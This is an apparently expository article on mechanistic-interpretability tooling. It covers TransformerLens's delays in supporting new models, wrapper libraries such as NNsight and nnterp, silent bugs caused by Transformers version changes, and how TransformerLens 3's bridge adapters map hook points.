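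| Gemma 2 | 27 Jun 2024 | Nanda, the library's creator | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 Dec 2024 | Meyer | 25 |
| Gemma | 21 Feb 2024 | outside contributor | 36 |
| Qwen2 | 7 Jun 2024 | first-time contributor | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19 Sep 2024 | first-time contributor | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 Jul 2024 | first-time contributor | 91 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 Sep 2023 | outside contributor | 118 |
| Mixtral | 8 Dec 2023 | outside contributor | 142 |

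The three models that Nanda or Meyer added took 2, 11 and 25 days. The median for the other seven was 86 days. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and two of them were Llama models that needed little new code. A plausible reason for the gap is that a maintainer can merge and release a port without waiting for anyone else, while an outside contributor first has to notice that the model is missing, learn how the library works and then wait for a review.

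A finished or nearly finished port could wait for months. The pull request for Yi, a model family from the Chinese company 01.AI, was opened at least 91 days before the port was released. GitHub numbers pull requests in the order people open them, and Yi's was number 494. Number 495, from the same contributor, came out on 28 January 2024, but Safety lists Yi in version 1.16.0, which came out on 28 April and also included Mixtral and Llama 3. Some of that time may have gone into corrections, but Meyer wrote that many pull requests had been waiting "for quite some time" when he became maintainer that April.

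Meyer worked on the library part time at first and hoped to work on it full time for at least a year. He cleared the pull requests in his first month, but many issues remained open. Reviewing a port could still take a while. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, a tracker of open-source projects, a contributor's port of LLaVA, a model that accepts images, drew 12 comments. The port came out in February 2025, about two months after the contributor opened the pull request.

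Support for the OLMo family took much longer. One contributor wrote a port of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts version, in about September 2024, and another started on the main OLMo models that winter. TransformerLens merged the combined work in about March 2026, roughly 18 months after the first piece. At least six people appear in the commit history. They corrected the models' normalization, fixed many formatting and type-checking errors, and then adapted the code to version 3 of the library. Part of the work was keeping the unmerged port up to date as the rest of the library changed.

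Meyer's main answer to the backlog was the bridge, and in 2025 he sought money for it on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. He asked for $10,000 to pay himself for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would cover his management of the library for the rest of that year. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit from the work, though he had no financial stake.

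$5,000 a month is a small sum for such a widely used package. A supporter on the same page counted more than 500 public GitHub repositories that depend on it, including some from Meta and from the AI safety organizations Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The funding was originally for two months, but Meyer later reported that it would cover full-time development until the end of the year. The plan was to reach a beta version within two months. The beta came out in 2025, but the finished version took until April 2026.

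In February 2026, Meyer stepped back and Larson became the primary maintainer. Larson had worked with Meyer before and had contributed to the project since the previous autumn. The change came at a busy time. Raschka's article covers ten open-weight releases between 27 January and 17 February alone, and Larson's first task was to finish version 3.0. In his announcement, Larson thanked contributors who had added models to the old system in the meantime and promised to deal with the remaining pull requests in the following month. He also said that a handful of frequently requested models still had no adapter.

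Version 3.1.0 was available by 30 April, according to the online package directory DepScope (*transformer-lens*, 2026). That was less than two weeks after 3.0, so infrequent releases probably did not delay support for new models.

The Gemma 4 port shows what a review involved under the new system. In *Feat/gemma4 adapters*, a volunteer, huseyincavusbi, proposed a single adapter for four versions of the model, with 45 tests. Another volunteer had recently opened a separate port of the same family, so Larson asked huseyincavusbi to build on that code and combine the best parts of both. The revised version was ready on 22 June, and Larson reviewed it that day. He saw that the largest model was repeating phrases such as "image image image" and asked for a comparison with the original Hugging Face model. If the original wrote normal text, the adapter had a bug, and if both repeated themselves,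 the likely cause was a text generation setting.

Larson's question was sensible, because an adapter that loops could mislead everyone who uses it. Still, two people had spent time on overlapping work, which the maintainer then had to reconcile. Better coordination might have saved a few weeks. A looser review would have shortened the lag by the first measure, but might have lengthened it by the stricter one.

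### Did lag change which models researchers studied?

It would make sense for researchers to choose models that their tools already support. A student with a three-month project can't wait two months for a port, and reusing published code for Gemma 2 is easier than writing new code for Llama 4. If researchers often do this, the field's results describe older models more than current ones.

Users told Meyer that missing models were a common frustration, and Nanda wrote on Manifund that he had often heard complaints about how hard it was to add them. Larson describes the announcement's goal as closing the gap between the models TransformerLens supports and those people want to study. All three knew the users well, but their own project was trying to solve the problem they described. None of them gives an example of a study that researchers dropped or moved to another model because a port was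 missing.

Some researchers didn't wait. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* analysed its design the same week. By September, Andy Arditi had published sparse autoencoders for the 20-billion-parameter version. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits an activation into many features, most of them inactive at any moment, which researchers try to interpret. Neuronpedia, a site for exploring such features, has a page called *gpt-oss-20b* with a set of about 131,000 features from the residual stream. The page doesn't list the software Arditi used to collect the activations. Researchers who can write their own hooks can avoid the lag, so it probably affects beginners more.

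Other factors can keep researchers on an older model. Training sparse autoencoders for every layer takes a lot of compute, so researchers tend to use models for which someone has already trained them. Neuronpedia's *fall update* announced support for Llama 3.3 70B "by popular demand", using a sparse autoencoder from Goodfire, an interpretability company. TransformerLens had added the model months earlier, on 31 December 2024, so a lack of TransformerLens support can't have been the last obstacle to hosting it. The model's size may have mattered more, since Neuronpedia described it as the biggest it had supported.

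Google DeepMind's choice of Gemma 3 had more to do with the model's abilities. Its interpretability team trained a large set of sparse autoencoders on that family, after an earlier set for Gemma 2. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* explains that a more advanced model should let the team analyse more complex behaviour. A company studying its own model also has little reason to wait for an outside library.

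A better test would count the papers that use each model before and after TransformerLens supports it, and compare those counts with the counts for similar models that were supported without delay. It would have to control for model size, licence terms and existing sparse autoencoders. Without such a test, the evidence that delays influenced which models researchers chose is anecdotal. The delays are well documented, at least for 2024, and they gave researchers a reason to look for tools that could run a new model's original code without waiting for a port.

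## What does wrapping the original code save, and what breaks it?

Because a wrapper runs a model's original code, nobody has to rewrite the architecture or convert its weights. With the wrapper NNsight, researchers can usually study a new model as soon as they can load it in Hugging Face Transformers. But their experiments then depend on the names and return values in the library's modeling files, and these can change in any release.

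### How NNsight reads and edits a running model

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. A Llama model, for example, contains a list of layers. Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP, and the MLP contains smaller modules such as `down_proj`, the matrix that projects back to the width of the residual stream. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how NNsight builds a second tree of the same shape. Each object in this second tree stands for one module, and researchers can read or overwrite its `.input` and `.output`.

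In the paper's main example, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three numbers inside layer 16 to 10, which makes the model produce words like "lie" instead of "truth". A shortened version looks like this:

```
with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    mlp = model.model.layers[16].mlp
    mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    result = model.output.save()
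```

The three indices in the brackets select every prompt in the batch, the last token, and three entries of that token's vector.

In the 2024 design, NNsight records the indented lines instead of running them immediately. When the block ends, it attaches a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a module runs, to each module the lines refer to. When the model reaches `down_proj`, the hook applies the recorded edit to the input, and the model continues with the changed numbers. NNsight then removes the hooks and keeps only the values the researcher marked with `.save()`. PyPI's *nnsight* page for version 0.8.4, from November 2026, describes the same kinds of reads and edits, but the researcher's code now runs in step with the model and receives each tensor when the model reaches it.

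In both designs, interventions have to follow the order of the computation. A researcher can add layer 3's output to layer 10's, but can't use layer 10's output to change layer 3 in the same run, because layer 3 has already finished. That experiment takes two runs, one to save the activation and one to insert it.

### What a wrapper saves

NNsight runs a model's original code, so supporting a new architecture doesn't require translating its configuration, converting its weights or writing new attention code. For the same reason, the outputs match the original model's if the researcher makes no edits. NNsight isn't limited to language models, and its developers say it can wrap any PyTorch module. However, Dumas warns users that it doesn't support all architectures, though he doesn't list the exceptions.

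Wrapped models also load faster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NNsight with the version of TransformerLens available at the time, which still used its own model code. They timed model loading and activation patching, which replaces an activation from one prompt with the activation from another.

| Model | Loading, TransformerLens | Loading, NNsight | Patching, TransformerLens | Patching, NNsight |
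|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.0 s | 3.5 s | 0.205 s | 0.073 s |
| Gemma 7B | 21.6 s | 6.4 s | 0.208 s | 0.227 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 s | 6.0 s | 0.332 s | 0.335 s |

They attribute the slower loading to TransformerLens's weight conversion. Patching took about the same time on the two larger models. Saving 15 seconds per load is convenient, but it matters much less than the weeks or months researchers waited for some ports.

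With `remote=True`, NNsight runs the same code remotely on NDIF, a shared research service that has hosted models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. This can bring back some of the wait for new models, because NDIF offers only the models its operators have chosen to load.

### What the user has to work out instead

GPT-2 and Llama name their modules differently, so a researcher running the "truth" experiment on both needs two versions of the module path.

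A wrong module name usually causes an error, but a name that the new model uses for a different module may not. In Qwen2, a researcher can get the residual stream between attention and the MLP by reading the input to `post_attention_layernorm`. The same line runs in OLMo 3 and returns a tensor of the expected shape, but that name belongs to a different normalization there, so the tensor is the attention output before it is added to the residual stream.

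NNsight therefore removes the need for a port, but each user has to do some of the work that a port's author would have done once for everyone. It also lacks features built into TransformerLens, such as each head's separate contribution to the residual stream or folded normalization scales. Researchers can calculate these from the original activations and weights, but they have to write the code themselves.

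pyvene is another wrapper for PyTorch models. The user describes an experiment as a set of options instead of writing it as code, for example "layer 0, component `mlp_output`, replace the value". The library then adds hooks that save and overwrite activations, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, describe. Researchers can save these options to a file and share them with the model. pyvene also keeps count of how often a module has run, so it can edit a recurrent network, which reuses the same module at every step, at one chosen step. Component names such as `mlp_output` are easier to remember than module paths, but someone has to define them for each type of model, and Wu and colleagues list more built-in model types as future work.

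### nnterp's shared names

nnterp puts one set of names on top of NNsight. For GPT-2, it renames `transformer.h` to `layers`, `attn` to `self_attn` and `transformer.ln_f` to `ln_final`. Llama needs fewer changes because nnterp's names are close to Llama's own. The original names continue to work, so a researcher can use nnterp for common tasks and plain NNsight for the rest.

Renaming modules doesn't standardize the format of what they return. A layer may return its hidden state (the residual stream leaving the layer) as a plain tensor or as the first item of a tuple. nnterp therefore has accessors, properties that find the right tensor in either case. For example, `model.layers_output[5]` always refers to the hidden state after layer 5, whether the researcher reads or replaces it. nnterp's *Documentation* lists similar accessors for the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP, and for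 the token embeddings and logits.

The return type also matters when nnterp skips a layer. To skip layer 7, for example, nnterp uses the layer's input as its output, and it has to put that tensor in a tuple if the surrounding code expects one.

If nnterp doesn't recognize a model's names, the user can supply them in a RenameConfig. For example, a model might keep its blocks in `transformer.encoder_layers` and call its attention module `attention`:

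```
RenameConfig(
    layers_name="transformer.encoder_layers",
    attn_name="attention",
)
```

Dumas's *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* introduces version 1.3.0 of nnterp. The paper's fullest example sets six names, whereas TransformerLens's converter for Qwen2 has 41 statements. The comparison favours nnterp because TransformerLens offers many more hook points. The paper leaves access to queries, keys and values, the MLP's intermediate activations, and the scores that route tokens between experts for later. A small set of names is easier to apply to a new architecture, but a researcher who studies individual attention heads will soon need activations that the set doesn't cover.

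It's unclear how many architectures nnterp supports. The paper's abstract gives 16 architecture families and more than 50 model variants, while a later section gives 21 families and refers to an appendix that lists 26 model classes. Grouping those classes by name, with the two Gemma 3 classes together and Mixtral under Mistral, gives 17 families, which matches neither of the paper's family counts. The appendix list is more useful than either count because researchers can check it for a particular class. It includes gpt-oss, which OpenAI released only about three months before the paper came out.

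### How one changed return type broke experiments

Starting with version 4.54 of Transformers, Qwen and Llama layers returned a tensor instead of a tuple. That version came out on 25 July 2025, according to overctrl's *release notes* (2025).

The change was probably a side effect of a cleanup. A layer used to return a tuple so that it could add the attention probabilities as a second item when a user asked for them. According to the release notes, *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, Hugging Face moved the handling of such requests out of the models' main code and cut the standard Llama files to about 500 lines. With only one item left to return, a layer no longer needed a tuple. The new return type isn't among the six breaking changes listed in the notes.

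To see the effect, take a batch of two prompts with three tokens each, in a model whose residual stream has a width of 4. The hidden state is a 2 × 3 × 4 tensor. Suppose it contains these numbers:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (5, 6, 7, 8) | (9, 10, 11, 12) |
| Prompt B | (13, 14, 15, 16) | (17, 18, 19, 20) | (21, 22, 23, 24) |

In the old version, `output` was a tuple whose first item, `output[0]`, was the whole tensor. In the new version, `output` is the tensor itself, so `output[0]` is only the row for prompt A.

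| Code | Before 4.54 | From 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | both prompts, 2 × 3 × 4 | prompt A only, 3 × 4 |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | (9, 10, 11, 12) and (21, 22, 23, 24) | (4, 8, 12) |
| `output[0][:] = 0` | sets both prompts to zero | sets only prompt A to zero |

The code in the second row is meant to read the last token's vector for each prompt, and in the old version it does. In the new version, the first index runs over tokens instead of prompts and the second runs over entries of the vector, so the result is the last entry of each of prompt A's three vectors. Multiplying this result by a matrix with four rows would cause an error, but averaging it or calculating its length would not. The logit lens also runs without an error on the whole of `output[0]`, because the normalization and the unembedding treat each token separately, but it leaves out every prompt after the first.

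The third row shows zero ablation, an edit researchers use to measure how much a layer matters. Suppose setting the layer's output to zero lowers the logit for the right answer by 6 on every prompt. With two prompts, the old code gives an average drop of 6, while the new code gives 3 because prompt B is unchanged. With a batch of 32, the new code gives an average drop of only about 0.19, and the researcher might conclude the layer hardly matters. A test on a single prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because the only prompt in the batch is also the first.

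Writing out every index gives some protection. `output[0][:, -1, :]` selects the same values as the shorter version under the old release, but raises an error under the new one because `output[0]` has only two dimensions. Code that replaced the entire output with a new tuple would usually fail too, since the next layer can't normalize a tuple.

Dumas doesn't estimate how many experiments the change affected. Such bugs are hard to count because the people affected may never find out. nnterp's accessors would have protected anyone using them, and its load-time tests caught the change on the first day.

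Old examples can still cause this problem. By November 2026, GPT-2's blocks also returned a plain tensor, while its attention modules still returned a tuple, according to PyPI. *nnsight*, a guide for coding agents from Orchestra Research, uses `output[0]` to read one GPT-2 block's output and `output[0][:] = 0` to set another's to zero. If an agent copied those lines into a program that handles several prompts at once, on a current version they would read and zero the output for only the first prompt. Removing `[0]` everywhere doesn't work either, because it is still needed for the attention modules.

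### Why values inside a module are more fragile

An attention module produces attention probabilities partway through its calculation and may discard them afterwards, so a hook on the module's input or output often can't reach them.

One way to get a model's attention probabilities is to hook a module they pass through. In GPT-2, this is a dropout module, which randomly zeroes some values during training and does nothing when a researcher runs the finished model. The method in the Orchestra Research guide reads the probabilities from that module's input. This only works if the architecture has such a module and the model runs the slower eager version of attention. If the code applies dropout with an ordinary function call, there is no module to hook.

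NNsight's more general `.source` feature lets a researcher pick out an intermediate result inside the function that a module runs. nnterp uses it to provide `model.attention_probabilities`. To add a new architecture, a contributor steps through the attention code to find where it computes the probabilities, usually just after the dropout. The contributor then writes a short function that points to that place and tests it on a dummy input. Users have to turn on attention probabilities when they load the model, which makes nnterp select eager attention.

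Dumas warns that this access depends heavily on the implementation and may break when Hugging Face renames a variable. Suppose the attention code stores the probabilities in `attn_weights` and a developer renames it `attn_probs`. The model's outputs stay the same and Hugging Face's tests still pass, but a tool that looks for the old name finds nothing. It would be worse if the old name remained but now held the scores before they became probabilities. The tool would then return a tensor with the right shape but the wrong contents, which is why nnterp checks that the probabilities sum to 1.

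Module outputs are safer to rely on than variables inside a function, because other parts of the model use them. Someone who changes what a layer returns also has to change the code that calls it, but they can change a variable inside a function without affecting anything else in Transformers. For example, the change to the rotation function in version 5.6.0 didn't affect code that read only the attention module's output. All 26 of nnterp's model classes worked for basic access when the paper came out, but four, including gpt-oss, did not yet have full support for attention probabilities.

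easyroutine, another interpretability library, copies the attention code instead. According to its easyroutine's *Module Wrapper* page, each supported model has a file that is basically a copy of its attention function with a hook added. The hook can't break when Hugging Face renames a variable, since the copy doesn't change. But the copy doesn't receive Hugging Face's corrections either, so for this one module the library has the same upkeep problem as a reimplementation.

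### What Transformers 5 changed

Version 5, released in January 2026, changed many things at once. *pypi transformers 5.0.0* describes several that affect code written for a wrapper.

| Change in version 5 | Effect on older code |
|---|---|
| No `model.language_model` shortcut in models that combine text and images | error until the user writes `model.model.language_model` |
| Rotary settings moved to `config.rope_parameters` | code that reads `config.rope_theta` may fail |
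| Separate text settings in the Qwen-VL family | `config.vocab_size` fails; `config.text_config.vocab_size` works |
| Weights can merge or split during loading | a hook may point to a module that no longer exists |
| Models load in the precision of the saved file | slightly different activations, with no error |
| No head masking or head pruning | old experiments need version 4 or new code |

The new loading system can affect hook points the most. Hugging Face's example joins the query, key and value matrices into a single layer, `qkv_proj`. A researcher who had been reading the output of `q_proj` would then have to cut the query part out of a longer vector, as with GLM's combined gate and up matrix. Version 5 also speeds up mixture-of-experts models by running the experts in batches or groups. If a single operation computes all the experts, a researcher can't hook one of them as a separate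 module.

The change in precision is easier to miss. Earlier versions loaded models in 32-bit precision unless the user chose otherwise, while version 5 keeps the format of the saved file. For many recent models that is bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits. Between 64 and 128, it can represent only multiples of 0.5, so an activation of 100.2 becomes 100. Someone who compares new activations with ones saved under version 4 may mistake this rounding for a difference between the models. Loading the model in 32-bit precision avoids the problem.

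Head masking let users switch off chosen attention heads, and Hugging Face advises anyone who needs it to stay on version 4. All models in version 5 accept extra named arguments, so they may silently ignore a leftover `head_mask` instead of rejecting it, and the researcher would then be measuring a model with every head switched on.

A wrapper offers another way to do the same experiment. In Llama, the input to the attention module's output projection contains the heads' results side by side. If each head has size 64, head 3 (counting from 0) occupies entries 192 to 255. Setting those entries to zero through NNsight removes that head's contribution.

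Reimplementations avoid some of these problems, because their own code determines what each hook returns. But they still read Hugging Face's configuration files and weights, so a change such as the new location of the rotary settings can break them too.

### Should researchers pin the version?

Pinning means telling the installer to use one exact version of a package. If a project pins Transformers to 4.53, its Llama layers will still return tuples next year, and a colleague who installs the same version will get the same behaviour. There is little reason not to pin the version for a finished paper.

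Staying on an old version of the library becomes a problem when the researcher wants a new model. Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* explains that models with release-day support arrive in a new version of the library. Other popular models usually follow within a week, and less popular ones take longer. OpenAI released gpt-oss 11 days after version 4.54 came out, so a project that had stayed on 4.53 to avoid the new return type could not have loaded the model through the library.

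A developer can also publish a modeling file alongside the weights, which a project pinned to an older version of Transformers may be able to run. nnterp accepts such models through the same `trust_remote_code` setting. This isn't reliable, because the file may itself need a newer version of Transformers. Hugging Face also warns that models published this way can be more fragile, for example when their weights need converting.

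A pinned version now falls behind quickly. A project that pinned Transformers at 5.0 in January 2026 was 22 minor releases behind by late October, when the current version was 5.22. Upgrading after that long brings in many changes at once, so if a result changes, it's hard to tell which of them caused it.

For most researchers, the best compromise is to pin the library version separately for each project and start new projects on a recent version. Before upgrading an existing project, they can save a few activations from a batch of at least two prompts, then compare the shapes and values after the upgrade. This comparison would have caught the change in 4.54 within minutes.

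Using separate versions of Transformers is less convenient for a study that compares an old model with a new one. The researcher can run each model under its own version and save the activations to disk, but then has to check that both runs used the same precision and token settings. Moving the whole study to the newer version and repeating the measurements on the old model is often simpler.

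## How does a bridge keep the same hook names across models?

In TransformerLens 3.0 and later, a class called TransformerBridge runs a model's original code, as NNsight does, but keeps the hook-point names the same for every model. It needs one adapter file per architecture.

### How the maintainers settled on a bridge

The bridge is closest to the general wrapper around Hugging Face models that Meyer suggested when he announced version 2.0. His other two ideas were plugins and reusable configurations.

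Reusable configurations would probably have helped least with unusual models. They make existing settings easier to combine, but someone would still have had to write new code for a feature like Gemma 2's soft caps.

Two years later, Larson explained why the project had chosen a wrapper. Larson called fitting every architecture into one implementation "a beautiful design in theory", because interpretability code written once worked on all of them. But each new architecture took a lot of work to add, and any difference from Hugging Face's version could be a bug. The library now also accepts plugins, so it uses two of Meyer's three ideas.

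### What an adapter contains

TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* divides an adapter into config attributes, a component mapping and weight conversions.

The config attributes describe the model in the bridge's own terms. For Llama, they include RMS normalization, rotary position encoding and an MLP with a gate. Another attribute records the normalization module's name for its small constant ε, because this name is `variance_epsilon` in Llama's code but differs in other models. There is also an attribute for the number of key and value heads, used when several query heads share a key head and a value head. If the contributor forgets to set it, the bridge reshapes the key and value weights as if every query head had its own.

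The component mapping is a nested list of parts. Each entry has a shared name on the left and the original module's name on the right, along with a bridge component, which is the wrapper that will hold the hook points. The full mapping for Llama has 16 entries. These are the ones that lead to the queries:

```
"blocks": BlockBridge(name="model.layers", submodules={
    "attn": PositionEmbeddingsAttentionBridge(name="self_attn", submodules={
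        "q": LinearBridge(name="q_proj"),
    }),
})
```

The weight conversions are rules for reshaping matrices. The rule for queries is `(n h) m -> n m h`, where n is the number of heads, h the size of each head and m the width of the residual stream. In the earlier example of a model with two heads of size 3 and a stream of width 8, this rule turns the 6 × 8 query matrix into a 2 × 8 × 3 tensor. If a model keeps its query, key, value and attention output weights in separate matrices, as most recent models do, a contributor can get the rules for all four with one line of code.

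HookedTransformer's converter for Qwen2 also reshaped these matrices, and a mistake there would have changed the model's output. The bridge computes with the original flat matrices and exposes the reshaped version as `W_Q` for inspection.

Finally, the contributor registers the adapter by adding it to three of the library's files. If they forget, the loading function can't find the adapter. The maintainers call this the most common silent failure.

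### Following a query from q_proj to its hook point

Suppose a researcher wants the queries from block 5 of a Llama model, counting from 0. In Hugging Face's code, the module that computes them is `model.layers.5.self_attn.q_proj`. The mapping translates this path one level at a time:

- `model.layers.5` becomes `blocks.5`.
- `self_attn` becomes `attn`.
- `q_proj` becomes `q`.

The bridge puts a wrapper around the original module and names it `blocks.5.attn.q`. The wrapper has two hook points. When the model runs, the normalized vector passes `hook_in`, the original `q_proj` multiplies it by its matrix, and the result passes `hook_out`. The researcher can read it like this:

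```
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache("The capital of France is")
queries = cache["blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out"]
```

The original module returns the queries for all heads side by side, so the small two-head model would produce a 1 × 5 × 6 tensor for a five-token prompt. The bridge reshapes this to 1 × 5 × 2 × 3 before passing it to the researcher's code, so the third index selects a head. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module*, the bridge reshapes queries, keys, values and the heads' results this way. With a wrapper like NNsight, users have to reshape the tensors themselves.

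### What changes for Qwen2 and GPT-2

The closer a new model is to an existing one, the less the adapter has to change. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* describes Qwen2 as nearly identical to Llama. Qwen2's adapter wraps the MLP in `MLPBridge` instead of `GatedMLPBridge`, but the path to the queries stays the same.

Even this small difference could confuse a contributor. When a model's first MLP gives the wrong output, TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends `GatedMLPBridge` and warns against `MLPBridge`. However, Qwen2 has a gated MLP, and its adapter uses `MLPBridge` on purpose. It is safest to copy the adapter of the most closely related model and then compare it with the original modeling file.

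GPT-2 needs a different mapping because it computes queries, keys and values with a single matrix.

| Shared name within a block | Llama | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ln1 | input_layernorm | ln_1 |
| attn.q | q_proj | first third of c_attn |
| attn.k | k_proj | second third of c_attn |
| attn.v | v_proj | last third of c_attn |
| attn.o | o_proj | c_proj |
| mlp.gate | gate_proj | none |
| mlp.in | up_proj | c_fc |
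| mlp.out | down_proj | c_proj |

GPT-2 uses the name `c_proj` for two matrices, one in attention and one in the MLP. The nested mapping distinguishes them because the adapter looks up each name only inside its parent module.

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads of size 64, so `c_attn` returns 2,304 numbers for each token, 768 each for the queries, keys and values. The adapter's `JointQKVAttentionBridge` wrapper cuts this vector into three and splits each part into heads. A researcher can read the combined vector at `blocks.5.attn.qkv.hook_out` or the queries alone at `blocks.5.attn.qkv.q_hook_out`. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, every attention wrapper also supports the standard names, so `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` returns GPT-2's queries too. The two lines of code above should therefore work on both models.

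The library has a similar wrapper for MLPs whose gate and up matrices are joined, as in GLM. Contributors can reuse the code that splits these tensors. The maintainers accept a new kind of wrapper only if its calculation differs fundamentally from that of every existing wrapper.

### New names and old names

Most of the bridge's hook names consist of the part of the model followed by `hook_in` or `hook_out`. HookedTransformer's names were less regular, but the bridge accepts them as aliases (alternative names for the same hook points) to avoid breaking old code.

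| Activation | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | hook_embed | embed.hook_out |
| Residual stream entering block 0 | blocks.0.hook_resid_pre | blocks.0.hook_in |
| Residual stream leaving block 0 | blocks.0.hook_resid_post | blocks.0.hook_out |
| Queries | blocks.0.attn.hook_q | blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out |
| Heads' results before the output matrix | blocks.0.attn.hook_z | blocks.0.attn.o.hook_in |
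| MLP output | blocks.0.hook_mlp_out | blocks.0.mlp.hook_out |

Attention scores and probabilities have special names, `hook_attn_scores` and `hook_pattern`, because they are intermediate values that aren't the input or output of any module.

An old hook name doesn't always have an obvious equivalent for its alias to point to. BLOOM and BERT normalize their token embeddings before the first block, so `hook_embed` could mean the vectors before or after that step. In the source code published on the TransformerLens site, the bridge uses the normalized vectors if there are any. It is harder to find an equivalent for `hook_pos_embed`, which in GPT-2 refers to the position vectors that the model adds to the token embeddings. Llama has no such vectors, so the alias points to the output of its rotary module, which contains the sines and cosines for rotating queries and keys. A script that adds `hook_embed`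 and `hook_pos_embed` to reconstruct the start of the residual stream works on GPT-2 but produces a meaningless sum on Llama.

New names can be ambiguous too. The documentation describes `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` once as the attention output and once as the residual stream after attention. In a Llama-style block, the latter is the attention output plus the block's input. The hook point is at the exit of the attention module, so it should give the attention output. A researcher can check this by adding the hooked tensor to the block's input and comparing the sum with the input to the second normalization.

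Larson writes that the aliases "have a real maintenance cost" and that version 4.0 may remove them. He expects them to last through all the 3.x releases and recommends the new names for new code. Short model names such as "gpt2" also produce a warning already, and the next major version will drop them in favour of full Hugging Face names such as "openai-community/gpt2".

### Weight processing as an option

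HookedTransformer folded the normalization scales into the next matrix and made several other changes to the weights when it loaded a model. The bridge doesn't change the weights by default, so its activations match Hugging Face's. Researchers who want the old behaviour call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists three changes besides folding that this call makes by default.

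Centring the matrices that write to the residual stream makes the entries of each contribution add up to zero. If an MLP would have added (1, 2, 6) to the stream, it now adds (−2, −1, 3), because the mean of 3 has been subtracted from each entry. In GPT-2, this doesn't affect later layers, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before they read the stream. This reasoning doesn't apply to RMS normalization, which doesn't subtract the mean.

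Another centres the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2, this shifts all the logits at a given position by the same amount, so logits of 5, 3 and 1 could become 2, 0 and −2. The probabilities stay the same, but the logits no longer match Hugging Face's.

The last moves each head's value bias into the bias of the attention output. A head averages its values with weights that sum to 1, so adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the average, and the model can add it once at the end.

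This choice can change the results of old scripts when people update them. Direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component contributes to a token's score, normally assumes folded weights. If someone changes only the line that loads the model, the script will run without an error but produce different numbers.

Compatibility mode changes the weights in place, and a researcher can get the original weights back only by reloading the model. The maintainers also warn against calling it twice. With `no_processing=True`, the call sets up the old names but leaves the weights untouched, which helps show whether an error comes from the processing or the adapter.

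Most old names probably work with or without this call, although the library's documentation is inconsistent. According to the compatibility guide, they work only after the call. But the source code registers them as soon as it builds the bridge, and the migration guide on the TransformerLens site describes them as working without the call. The call does change the meaning of a few names. For example, after the call, the hook points for each head's query, key and value inputs give the residual stream before normalization, as they did in HookedTransformer.

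Processing also has to suit the architecture. The contributors who added NVIDIA's Nemotron models turned folding off because Nemotron, like Gemma, stores its normalization scales minus one, and the general code would not have added the one back. They also turned it off for Microsoft's BitNet, which has extra normalizations inside attention and the MLP. A researcher who compares GPT-2 with Nemotron in compatibility mode may therefore be comparing folded weights with unfolded ones.

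### Adapters from outside packages

A contributor who doesn't want to wait for a review can publish an adapter separately. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* describes two ways to register one. A script can call `register_adapter()` with the adapter and the architecture's name. If the adapter is in a package that others will install, the author can declare it in the package's settings file, and TransformerLens finds it automatically the first time someone loads a model.

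With both methods, the bridge looks for an adapter registered under the exact architecture name in the model's configuration file, for example `LlamaForCausalLM`. If an installed package declares an adapter for an architecture that TransformerLens already covers, the library logs a warning and keeps its own version. A researcher who prefers the outside version has to register it explicitly in the script. This rule prevents the installation of an unrelated package from changing how Llama runs without the user's knowledge.

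With this system, a volunteer could have shared a Gemma 4 adapter while the maintainers were still reviewing it. However, users have to judge for themselves whether the adapter is correct, because the lookup checks only its name.

Anyone maintaining an outside adapter also has to keep up with two libraries, since Hugging Face may rename a module and TransformerLens may change its wrappers. The example package in the guide accepts any TransformerLens version from 3.0 onward, so it would install alongside version 4.0 even if that release broke the adapter. Developers could avoid this by limiting the package to versions below 4.0.

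### Where the bridge recomputes attention

The simplest attention wrapper runs a hook on the input, calls the original Hugging Face module and runs a hook on the output. This is called delegation. The original code computes the output, so the output should match exactly, and the wrapper doesn't need its own attention code.

Delegation can't provide every hook point researchers want, because the original module doesn't return its attention scores. The eager version does return the probabilities, but only after using them, so changing them has no effect on the output.

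For models with rotary position encoding, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, the bridge therefore carries out the attention calculation itself. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.position_embeddings_attention module* uses the word "reimplements" for this. The wrapper does the following:

1. It calls the original modules to compute queries, keys and values, with a hook point after each.
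2. It rotates the queries and keys, with hook points at `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`.
3. It computes the scores, with a hook point at `hook_attn_scores`.
4. It converts the scores to probabilities, with a hook point at `hook_pattern`.
5. It averages the values and applies the original output matrix.

A researcher can now set a head's attention to "France" to zero at `hook_pattern`, and the change will carry through to the prediction. But the maintainers have to reproduce every variation in the original calculation. Their code handles shared key and value heads, normalized queries and keys, attention windows and soft caps, which also needed settings in HookedTransformer.

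Larson writes that the bridge applies the familiar hooks to the real Hugging Face model. This is true of the embeddings, the projection matrices and the loop over the blocks, but only partly true of attention in most of the popular model families.

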